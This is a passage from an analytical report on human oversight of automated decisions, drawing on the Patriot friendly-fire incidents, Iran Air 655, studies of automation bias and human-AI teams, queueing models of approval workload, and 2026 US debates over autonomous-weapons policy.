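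After the Tornado, commanders improvised an approval gate to get a second look before any shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but ordered them to keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April the radar picked up interference and reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because one battery was in automatic mode and had a target, it fired once a launcher was ready. Hawley explains that the interceptor switched on its own seeker near the supposed target, found no missile and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Nathan White, died.

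The gate failed because it controlled whether the launchers were made ready, not whether they fired. The director meant his order as "get ready", but the batteries were in automatic mode, so it made them fire. The same knob similarly had two meanings in the Airbus that crashed near Strasbourg. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. A line on the screen saying "automatic mode: will fire as soon as a launcher is ready" would have given him the missing decision status.

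American Patriot units fired on 11 targets in the war, and two of them (18%) were friendly aircraft. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 coalition flights and nine enemy missiles, so the units mistakenly fired on only about one flight in 20,000. A crew could work with the system for months without seeing it make a serious error, so it seems very likely to trust the system too much.

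The general who asked for Hawley's investigation described the crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". According to a 2003 Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft.

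The Board recommended giving operators more control. After the second incident, the Air Force went further and barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. There is rarely time to ask permission to hit a ballistic missile, so Hawley thinks this took Patriot out of combat. Luckily, no more missiles came. Hawley still supports using the automatic mode against a mass missile attack, because a crew checking each target would be overwhelmed. How much the system should be allowed to decide therefore depends on what else is in the sky at the time.

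### Iran Air 655

The Patriot crews believed incorrect information from a machine. Fifteen years earlier, the crew of an American cruiser had made a mistake even though their machine was largely right. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of people's role in air defence, also examines the cruiser case and the airliners shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and near Tehran in 2020.

On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's combat system, Aegis, correctly tracked the Airbus as it climbed and picked up a transponder code of the kind civilian aircraft use. But crew members reported an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The aircraft did not reply to radio warnings. The captain, Will Rogers, authorised the launch of two missiles, which killed all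 290 people on the airliner.

The US Navy's investigators compared the crew's reports with the data Aegis had recorded. One operator had linked a military transponder code to the airliner. The code probably came from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left the equipment pointing at the airport instead of following the track. Once somebody had said "F-14", others interpreted what they saw to fit, which the investigators called *scenario fulfilment*.

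The report of a descent is harder to explain. The large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. In the middle of a gun battle, a crew member had to read its altitude from a small display, read it again later and compare the two numbers. Later analysts have also pointed to a change in track numbers. Aegis had changed the airliner's number to match the one another ship was using, and the old number went to a distant aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received data on that aircraft instead of the airliner.

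Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. That is far longer than the Patriot crews had, and he had complete authority. The investigators thought he might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis. He relied on other people's summaries of the data, which were wrong.

Telling operators to be more sceptical of computers would not have helped here, and might have made things worse. If the display had shown "climbing" next to the track, Rogers could have checked the spoken reports against it. The case was famous among researchers, who discussed it alongside Three Mile Island as a warning about complex control systems. Hawley later searched two decades of the Army's human-factors reviews of Patriot and found no mention of either case.

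### Where oversight breaks down

In both disasters, a person's mistake was only the last of several failures. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways such arrangements fail into five groups, from purely technical faults to pressure from society. This report adds the examples from 2003 in the right-hand column.

| Where the failure lies | Examples in the taxonomy | In the Patriot shoot-downs |
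|---|---|---|
| The machine | Errors, unexpected inputs or behaviour | Interference produced a missile that did not exist |
| The process | Too little time, power or support | A battery worked without its communications gear |
| The interface | Incomplete or confusing output, poor training | An order to get ready also released a shot |
| The person | Automation bias, fatigue, lack of courage | A crew accepted the symbol on the screen |
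| Outside circumstances | Unreasonable laws, expectations or workplace demands | The Army expected crews to fire early and trust the system |

The groups overlap, since the Army's expectations also shaped what the crew believed, and the list doesn't show how common each failure is. It is useful for checking designs and investigations. If investigators find a cause only in the fourth row, they have probably stopped too early.

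Chiodo and colleagues also distinguish three arrangements by how much a person's answer can change the result, using route planning as an example. In "trivial monitoring", the software offers one route and the person can only accept or reject it. In an "endpoint action", the software offers several and the person picks one. In an "involved interaction", the person and the software go back and forth, with the person deciding early on where to go and what matters, and later how to refine the route. Trivial monitoring is the most exposed to failures in the fourth row, because a passive person is more likely to get tired, trust the machine too much or lack the nerve to stop it.

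The drone's approval gate is trivial monitoring in this sense, so a formal argument about computation and a set of psychology experiments point to the same weakness. Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction, but they model the person as a source of answers that stays the same however often the machine asks, whereas real people tire of questions. Legal responsibility for the result also becomes harder to establish the more often the work passes between person and machine.

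### Someone to blame

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the person overseeing an automated system often serves as a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, in her account the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France 447, where public attention focused on the operators and pilots, even though the systems' design had left them confused about what was happening.

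The Patriot cases only partly support her. US Central Command decided that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed the rules and fired in what they took to be self-defence. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that investigators found no negligence. The British inquiry named eight contributory factors, most of them to do with design, planning and procedure.

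The second case fits much better. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, saying he had enough information to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight. The director was working under an arrangement his commanders had improvised, with a machine whose makers knew it misidentified targets. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

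In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that they rest on the untested assumption that people can provide it. The evidence he collected suggested that people mostly cannot. He argues that the policies also do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm. Green would require an agency to show that the algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight works before adopting it, and to submit that evidence for public review.

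Hawley had seen the same thing in the Army. Patriot was supposed to operate under "positive human control", a term nobody had clearly defined. Officials considered the requirement met if there was "a warm body" at the console. He argues that a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

Green's conclusion doesn't follow for every kind of oversight. In the 1993 experiment, people who only had to watch the engine caught nearly every fault, while similar people who had the same task alongside other work caught a third. Responsibility can also improve performance. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that people made fewer errors of automation bias when they were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. But those people had reliable gauges to check, whereas the Patriot crew was missing codes that greater accountability would not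 have supplied.

### Training, better decisions and joint tests

Training helps up to a point. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey taught people to use an automated aid for diagnosing faults, and let some of them experience its failures during training. Those people checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. In the experiment that compared pairs with individuals, training about automation bias reduced how often people followed bad advice, but not how often they missed events the computer did not report.

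Patriot crews did not practise handling failures. An Army board criticised their training as "rote drills", which crews passed by completing the steps in the right order. Hawley wants trainees to face difficult cases until they learn when to trust the system. The Army has since added situations like those of 2003 and taught crews how to question the system's identifications. By 2017, though, it had not substantially lengthened the training, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Simulators also cannot prepare crews for failures that nobody has anticipated.

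Another remedy is to give people fewer decisions, only those that need judgement, and let the software handle routine detours within an operating envelope. Long gaps between requests may bring back the boredom, so people need other useful work that they can put down quickly.

Designers can also plant errors so that operators see them more often. Software at many airports inserts pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and notifies the screener afterwards. A drone's software could likewise insert wrong proposals that it would never carry out. If an operator sees 50 proposals a day and one of them is wrong, adding four planted errors would raise the share of wrong ones from 2% to about 9%.

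Planted errors also measure h directly, but a precise estimate requires many of them. An operator who catches 12 out of 20 has a measured h of 0.6, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.81. With 120 out of 200, the range narrows to between about 0.53 and 0.67. Planted errors also test only the kinds of error the designer thought of, and the operator may be much worse at catching other kinds.

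Testing the operator and the machine together would supply the evidence that Green asks for. Such tests measure how often the pair makes the right decision, with ordinary crews, realistic workloads and unexpected events. Operators' opinions are no substitute because, as Hawley notes, people who are new to a system are unaware of what they don't know about it. The Army's testers treated soldiers' performance as a support issue rather than as part of the system's performance. They also often used crews with too little training, which makes it impossible to tell a bad design from an unprepared operator.

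The Army did most of its serious testing when a system was nearly finished and little money or time was left to change it, which Hawley compares to going over a waterfall. Testing a cheap prototype with a few experienced operators could reveal a confusing order, such as "bring your launchers to ready", years earlier.

In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software that it had written partly to prevent a repeat of the 2003 shootdowns of friendly aircraft. It also tried a larger command centre, reasoning that two people in a van could no longer make firing decisions alone. Mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too common in the test. Army evaluators concluded that the new version demanded more of its operators than the current training standard prepared them for. The request to release the software to the troops reported that all was well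 with the system and, Hawley writes, mostly ignored the problems with human performance.

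## What the limit costs in time, staff and accuracy

Even an operator who catches most of the software's errors takes time to answer and has to be paid for that time. If the software already chooses routes better than the operator does, asking the operator may also lead to worse decisions. The delay, the expense and the risk of worse decisions are the main arguments for letting machines decide more.

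### Approval as a queue

If many drones share one reviewer, their requests form a queue. The simplest mathematical model of a queue assumes that requests arrive at random, on average λ a minute, and that one reviewer takes them in order and clears μ a minute while busy. As long as λ is smaller than μ, the average time between sending a request and receiving the answer is

1/(μ − λ)

A reviewer who needs 30 seconds per request on average has a μ of 2. If one request arrives each minute, an answer takes 1/(2 − 1) = 1 minute, half of which is the review itself. At 1.8 requests a minute, it takes 1/(2 − 1.8) = 5 minutes. The last column of the table shows how many answers would miss the four-minute deadline for the drone's detour under the same model.

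| Requests a minute | Reviewer's time in use | Average time to an answer | Answers after four minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 1 minute | 2% |
| 1.4 | 70% | 1.7 minutes | 9% |
| 1.8 | 90% | 5 minutes | 45% |
| 1.9 | 95% | 10 minutes | 67% |

At 1.8 requests a minute, the delay is five minutes even though the reviewer is free a tenth of the time, because requests arrive unevenly and a reviewer can't use a quiet spell to answer requests that haven't come in yet. A backlog shrinks on average at the rate of the spare capacity, μ − λ. A backlog of five requests takes an average of five minutes to clear when requests arrive at one a minute, but 25 minutes when they arrive at 1.8, and another bunch will probably arrive before then. Delays may be longer with real drones than in the model, because a headwind that slows one drone also slows its neighbours, and they all send requests at once.

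The delay also affects whether asking is worthwhile, so a limit that suits one drone can be wrong for a fleet. The rule for when a machine should ask used a fixed penalty of 5 for delay. If that is the penalty for waiting one minute, it rises to 25 at 1.8 requests a minute, far above the level of about 11 at which the drone over the village should stop asking.

Near full load, a small cut in requests greatly reduces the delay. If the drones send one-ninth fewer requests, so that 1.6 arrive each minute, the average delay halves to 2.5 minutes. A designer could achieve this by widening the operating envelope to include some detours over open fields. Filtering out half the requests would cut the delay to about 55 seconds if the rest took no longer to review than requests do now. They would probably take longer, because only the hard cases would be left. At 45 seconds each, the delay would be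 about 2.3 minutes.

Reviewers can also work in batches. Checking five detours together on one map might take 100 seconds, compared with 150 seconds one at a time. At 1.8 requests a minute, batching would then cut the average delay from five minutes to a little over three, by a standard approximation. At one request a minute, it would raise the delay from one minute to nearly four, because the early requests wait for the batch to fill. Batches therefore suit busy reviewers and decisions that can wait, though someone looking at five routes at once may give each one less thought.

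Adding a second reviewer is the most effective option, but also the most expensive. Two people sharing the queue of 1.8 requests a minute would answer in about 38 seconds on average, but each would be idle for more than half the shift.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can run at once *fan-out*, and estimate it from two times. The neglect time, NT, is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. The interaction time, IT, is how long a person needs to put it right. The formula is

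NT/IT + 1

If a drone can fly unattended for 90 seconds and each intervention takes 15, the operator can deal with six other drones before the first needs help again. One operator can therefore handle 90/15 + 1 = 7 drones.

The formula assumes that the operator turns to each drone the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time to the interaction time. If each drone waits 15 seconds for the operator, the number falls to 90/(15 + 15) + 1 = 4. They treat even this figure as an upper limit.

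They measured how long drones waited in their simulated attacks on air defences, with four drones per operator. Drones waited an average of 82 seconds while the operator worked out what to do, and 35 seconds while the operator finished with another drone. They waited 264 seconds because the operator hadn't noticed that they needed anything. Counting these delays cut the predicted number of drones an operator could control by 36% for the group with veto boxes, and by up to 67% for the other groups.

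So the queue caused the shortest of the three delays, and inattention caused the longest. Much of the staffing cost blamed on the limit may come from poor reporting. A clear alert that a drone is circling takes little to add, and would let the same operator look after more drones. But only three people used each version of the display, so the percentages are rough.

The formula also leaves the operator no idle time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Keeping the operator within that limit would reduce the seven drones to about five. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling Workload Impact*, found that busier operators leave vehicles waiting longer. In the queue model, by contrast, the reviewer works equally well at any load.

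In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood directly measured how many robots one person can operate at once. People steered simulated robots through mazes in search of hidden targets. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and Olsen and Wood counted how many were active on average. Some paid volunteers had made little effort in earlier trials, so later trials were races with cash prizes.

| What the robot does at an obstacle | Crowded maze | More open maze | Crowded maze, small screen |
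|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bounces off and tries again | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Plans a way round what it can sense | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

One person could run nine of the planning robots in the more open maze but only five in the crowded one, so a manufacturer can't honestly quote a single figure for a robot. The small screen, which forced people to scroll, lowered the number a person could run for every type of robot. Tripling the speed of the simplest robots also cut the number, from 2.5 to 0.9, because they reached the next obstacle sooner.

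In one of the tests, each robot also needed slightly more attention when more were active, probably because people spent longer checking on them and remembering what each was doing. The formula treats interaction time as constant, so it tends to overestimate how well people can manage large fleets.

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* compares nine studies in which one person handled between 1 and 12 drones or missiles. When the software helped with navigation but needed approval for mission decisions, one person managed four or five. People managed 8 to 12 only when the software navigated or ran the mission itself and they could at most veto its decisions. Replacing approval with a veto seems to double the number of vehicles per person, but the tasks also differed. The 12 vehicles were cruise missiles, which fly one way and leave little time for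 a person to step in.

The largest number of drones a person can manage may not be the best number to assign. The same paper describes a model of an attack mission that penalizes fuel use, missed targets and delays. Performance fell sharply beyond about five drones, but the total penalty was lowest with two to four.

Some companies now work with much higher ratios. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 driverless cars, or one for every 43 cars. If every car were on the road and each request took a minute, the formula implies that a car would have to drive at least 42 minutes between requests.

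### Accuracy with and without a person

The time and wages would be well spent if a person and a machine together made better decisions than either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations so that results could be compared across tasks.

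Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and the person made the final decision, much as at an approval gate.

| Type of experiment | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
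| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |

Few experiments tested creative tasks, so the gain there could be due to chance, though the difference between creative tasks and choices was statistically significant. The last two rows matter more for approval gates. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%. Together they reached 69%, so people would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

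Comparing people and machines working together with the better of the two working alone sets a demanding standard. An employer has to know in advance which is better, and picking the higher of two noisy scores afterwards slightly overstates its performance. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that comparing the combination with people alone can be the useful test where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

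*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find, read and combine 420 newer papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis, and its results were similar. People and AI together did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The shortfall is based on only 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without eight outliers, so it doesn't show that the problem has grown. Many of the experiments presumably used weaker models than today's, since peer review takes months.

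In the newer analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled a different part of the task. For the drone, the software might forecast how long the battery will last while the operator judges whether the village is safe to cross. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had fixed such a split in advance. The newer comparison is exploratory, and experiments with a split may have differed from the rest in other ways.

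Most of the early experiments also gave people little chance to learn. A reanalysis of the papers behind the 2024 results, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found tentative evidence that results were better when people learned afterwards whether they had been right. Explanations were associated with better results when people also had this feedback, and with worse results when they didn't. An operator who rejects a detour can't learn when to trust the software without hearing how the flight ended, so a short report after each flight would help.

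### When an AI does better alone

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation of how combining opinions can make a decision worse. In its model, a person and an AI each have evidence about an unknown quantity, such as the minutes of battery a drone has left. The person already has some of the AI's evidence but treats the AI's estimate as entirely independent. If the drone's operator and the software both rely on the same wind forecast, for example, the operator takes their agreement as confirmation and counts the forecast twice.

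Let B be the precision of the background knowledge that both start with, H that of the person's evidence and A that of the AI's. Let s be the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The model gives these average squared errors:

| Who decides | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 1/(B + H) |
| AI alone | 1/(B + A) |
| Person with the AI's estimate | 1/T + 2sA/T², where T = B + H + A |

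If B = H = 1 and s = 0.45, the person alone has an error of 0.50. An AI with a precision of 1.2 has an error of 0.45 alone and 0.42 with the person, so the combination is best. If the AI's precision is 2, the combination's error falls to 0.36, but the AI's error alone is 0.33. The person does better with the AI than without it, but the AI would do better alone, which matches the average result of the experiments.

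Setting the last two errors in the table equal gives the precision above which the AI alone beats the person it assists:

A = [H − 2sB + √((H − 2sB)² + 8sH(B + H))] / 4s

With B = H = 1, the threshold falls quickly as the overlap grows.

| Share of the AI's evidence the person already has | AI alone is best once its precision exceeds the person's by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 20% | 3.1 |
| 45% | 1.55 |
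| 67% | 1.10 |
| 75% or more | 1.00 |

When the overlap is above 75%, combining the person and the AI is never the best choice. Above 50%, a weak enough AI makes the person perform worse than they would alone.

A person who allowed for the overlap correctly would never do worse than the AI alone, so the threshold exists only because people count the overlapping information twice. Amin and colleagues suggest that training and better interfaces could raise the threshold. The drone might report that its battery forecast uses the wind forecast already on the operator's screen, and list the battery's temperature as new evidence. In the model, if AI keeps improving but people don't get better at using it, the AI alone eventually does better than a person using it. This assumes that the overlap stays the same as AI improves, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring the overlap in real work to future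 research.

### What average accuracy leaves out

The promise to keep humans in the loop rests on the assumption that people decide better than AI. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* points out that this isn't always true. The evidence on delay, staffing and accuracy strongly supports a higher limit on what machines may decide when decisions are frequent and mistakes all do about the same harm. It supports this less strongly when a few mistakes do most of the harm.

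Suppose a fleet's software makes 10,000 routing decisions and gets 100 wrong. Ninety-eight of the errors cost 10 each, and the other two cause crashes that cost 10,000 each. An operator who must approve every route prevents one of the crashes but also rejects some good routes, which raises the number of wrong decisions to 150. Accuracy drops from 99% to 98.5%, while the total cost of errors drops from 20,980 to 11,490. An experiment with 500 of these decisions would have about a 10% chance of including either crash, so it would probably show the loss of accuracy but not the benefit.

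This reply to the efficiency case works only if the operator prevents crashes, and people are especially bad at catching rare errors. They are most likely to help when they know something the software doesn't, for instance that the village is holding a fair. Amin and colleagues would call this a case of low overlap.

People may also want a human decision for reasons other than accuracy. Villagers may accept a flight over their homes more readily if a person they can identify approved it, can explain it and could lose their job over it. A local council could reasonably require human approval for that reason, even if the software chose better routes. But if the operator approves every request without reading it, the requirement only gives the villagers someone to blame.

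Requiring approval also helps the company find mistakes, because each rejected detour is a case that its software may have misjudged. When a drone decides alone, the company learns of the drone's mistakes mainly through accidents and complaints. The company could get much of the same information more cheaply by having people review a random sample of flights afterwards. The need for information is therefore a better argument for thorough reports than for a low limit.

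### Competition between companies

Even a company that wants a low limit may struggle to keep one. If an operator earns $40 an hour and supervises four drones, supervision costs $10 per drone each hour. With ten drones per operator it costs $4, and a rival that has dropped approval can charge less.

The table gives invented yearly profits, in millions of dollars, for one of two identical companies. If both drop approval, competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers, and accidents drive some customers away.

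| | Rival keeps approval | Rival drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps approval** | 10 | 4 |
| **Company drops approval** | 14 | 7 |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns more by dropping approval, and the same is true for the rival. So both drop it and earn 7, when each could have earned 10 if both had kept it. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, and armed forces that fear a faster enemy can face a similar one.

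A regulator can change the outcome by requiring both companies to keep approval. Making companies pay for more of the harm they cause can also work. If dropping approval costs a company a further 5 in damages, its profit from dropping it is 9 or 2, and keeping approval is more profitable in both cases. Some markets may need neither remedy, because customers who can tell which service is safer may pay more for it.

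If a rule requires only approval, companies can compete by giving each operator more drones, say 12 instead of four. Each drone still needs a click to cross the village, but the operator has a third of the time for each request and will probably catch fewer errors. Regulators would therefore need to check staffing and response times as well as the limit itself, and companies might not publish those details. Senator Markey's office (2026) reported in March that safety practices for the remote assistants of driverless cars varied widely between American companies, and criticised the companies' lack of transparency about how they use these assistants.

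## Limits on machine decisions in weapons policy

Armed forces also have to decide how much a weapon may do by itself, when its mistakes can kill people and enemies try to cause those mistakes. In the United States, the main rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, which was issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. Because the directive is department policy rather than law, the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

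### Three classes of weapon

The directive classifies a weapon by its operator's role in targeting, regardless of how advanced its software is. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches the three classes to the usual terms for a human's place in relation to the loop.

| Class | What the operator does | Phrase | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
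| Semi-autonomous | Selects the target or a specific group of targets | In the loop | A missile that steers itself to a tank a soldier has picked |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Watches, and can halt an attack | On the loop | A Patriot battery in automatic mode |
| Autonomous | Activates the weapon, which then selects and attacks targets | Out of the loop | A drone that searches an area for radars and dives on one it detects |

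A guided missile counts as semi-autonomous even if nobody can call it back, because a person chose what it should hit. The classification doesn't depend on how carefully the person chose. If software highlights a vehicle and a soldier accepts it as a target after two seconds, a human is in the loop, just as if an analyst had studied the vehicle for an hour.

### What the directive requires of people

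According to the Congressional Research Service, American policy does not ban weapons that choose their own targets or require a person to control every attack, although news reports often describe it in one of these ways. Every weapon under the directive, including an autonomous one, must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This judgment covers how, when, where and why to use the weapon, so a commander can exercise it before launch and leave the choice of individual targets to the machine.

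In a 2018 paper, the US government explained that "appropriate" has no fixed meaning and can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. This flexibility makes sense because a rule requiring approval for each shot might suit a drone over a city but would cripple a ship's defences against missiles. But the phrase sets no minimum, so it is hard to think of a design that would clearly violate it.

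The directive is more exact about the limits of an attack. Tests must show that a weapon completes its attacks within the time, area and other constraints its commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the attack or get further operator input before continuing.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy air-defence radars in a square ten kilometres on each side within the next 40 minutes. After 35 minutes the drone detects a radar just outside the square. It can request the operator's permission to attack, but if the enemy is jamming the radio, it has to leave the radar alone. The rule wouldn't help if the drone misidentified an airport's radar inside the square as a military one. The drone would be within all its bounds by its own measurements, so it wouldn't request permission.

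The directive's reporting duties are more limited. It requires that the weapon's controls and displays be easy for trained operators to understand, and that the weapon give them feedback on its status. It gives much less detail on whether operators should learn why the weapon picked a particular target.

Senior officials also have to approve most autonomous weapons. The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a third official responsible for research or procurement must agree before formal development and again before the weapon goes into use. The directive exempts some weapons from this review, such as those that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks, provided that a person supervises them and they target equipment, not people. The deputy secretary can waive the review for "urgent military need". The defence act for 2026 requires the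 department to notify Congress when that happens.

### Any lawful use

In 2026 the American debate shifted from what the limit should be to who may set it. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued an AI strategy in which he told officials to write "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts within 180 days. Under those terms, a supplier could no longer forbid particular lawful uses of its model.

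Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to give up its exceptions for two uses of its models, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that the best AI models were not yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, but he did not object to partly autonomous ones. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use, but that a company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out.

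On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law.

The two sides' stated intentions on weapons were closer than their quarrel made them appear, but the two kinds of limit differed in how easily they could be changed. No American statute requires a person to approve each strike, and the department can rewrite or waive its own directive, so a contract allowing "any lawful use" leaves the limit almost entirely to the department. An exception written into the contract would still apply if the department rewrote the directive.

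OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon the same day. The wording it published bars the military from using OpenAI's model to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. This restricts less than it seems to, because the directive doesn't require human control of each attack.

Elected officials, unlike Anthropic's managers, answer to voters for how a country fights. A supplier can't see most of the operations in which the military uses its model. But the supplier may know better than anyone how the model fails, and a company can normally refuse to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe. The supplier's knowledge is a strong argument for requiring it to report its test results to the buyer, but a weaker one for letting it veto military uses of the model.

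On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum ordering a rewrite of Directive 3000.09, as part of a wider push for the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version by 8 December 2026. The secretary must tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, so Congress may learn of a revision before the public does.

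The rewrite could change which weapons the rules cover as well as what the rules require. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the definitions while keeping their basic structure, and sees the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap. For example, if a new directive treated a drone as semi-autonomous because a person had approved a list of target types, the drone could avoid the senior review without any change to its software.

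### The Senate committee's bill

Congress was working on its own rules, which would be harder to change than a directive. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The sponsors were reacting partly to the Anthropic dispute. Coons' office refers in *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026) to the department's attempts to "blacklist" AI companies that insisted on safeguards.

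The draft directs the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. It keeps the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but, unlike the directive, lists what is required to meet that standard. Operators must be able to supervise the weapon and to intervene or end its use of force, and fail-safe mechanisms must allow manual control. Controllers must receive adequate monitoring data, and the department must keep records of how each weapon selected its targets, including the logic it used.

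The draft thus combines a limit on autonomy with a duty to report. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, a separate bill by Senator Mark Kelly from which the committee took substantial parts, is more explicit about reporting. It would require that operators have enough information on "system status and decision logic" to understand the weapon and control what it does. This information would be very close to a report of the weapon's decision status.

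The committee would also set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Kelly's version, modelled on aviation reporting systems, covers cases in which a weapon selected the wrong target but nobody fired. If a missile battery kept labelling friendly aircraft as missiles, the repository would have a record of it before anyone died. Operators could also report unreliable weapons or poor displays without fear of reprisal.

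Kelly's bill has large gaps. Its design requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and several only "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could build a weapon without a radio and then argue that supervision is not appropriate for it. The bill also requires manual control when an enemy is jamming the weapon, but a distant operator may then have no link to it.

The Coons–Reed bill would require a weapon to have a manual override only until AI reaches a reliability "comparable to manned systems", according to the *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) from Coons' office. This legal test reflects the argument that the case for asking a person weakens as machines improve, but it would be hard to pass honestly. Suppose crewed aircraft attack the wrong target once in 1,000 attacks. To be 95% confident that a machine does no worse, testers would need about 3,000 realistic attacks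 without a mistake. They might have to start again after any significant software update.

The Pentagon's office for operational testing would run those tests. The committee wants to put that office in charge of checking that weapons work against enemies who adapt. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

Other senators wanted stricter rules. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would let AI support human judgment but not replace it in decisions with serious consequences, including lethal targeting and some cyber operations (*Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop*, Small Wars Journal, 2026). Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) found in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that the proposals in Congress left important gaps in the protection of civilians.

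None of this was law by 8 December 2026. In July, a vote to take up the Senate bill failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes it needed, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). The House had passed its own bill by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). Both chambers released new versions on 8 December, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) shows that some differences were still unsettled.

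### The words allies use

America's allies use similar phrases, and most of them are just as flexible.

| Who | Key phrase | What it means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| United States (2012) | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | People may make their judgments before launch |
| Britain (2022) | "context-appropriate human involvement" | A person supervises in real time, or sets the weapon's operating parameters beforehand |
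| NATO (2021) | "appropriate human-machine interaction" | People can disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways |
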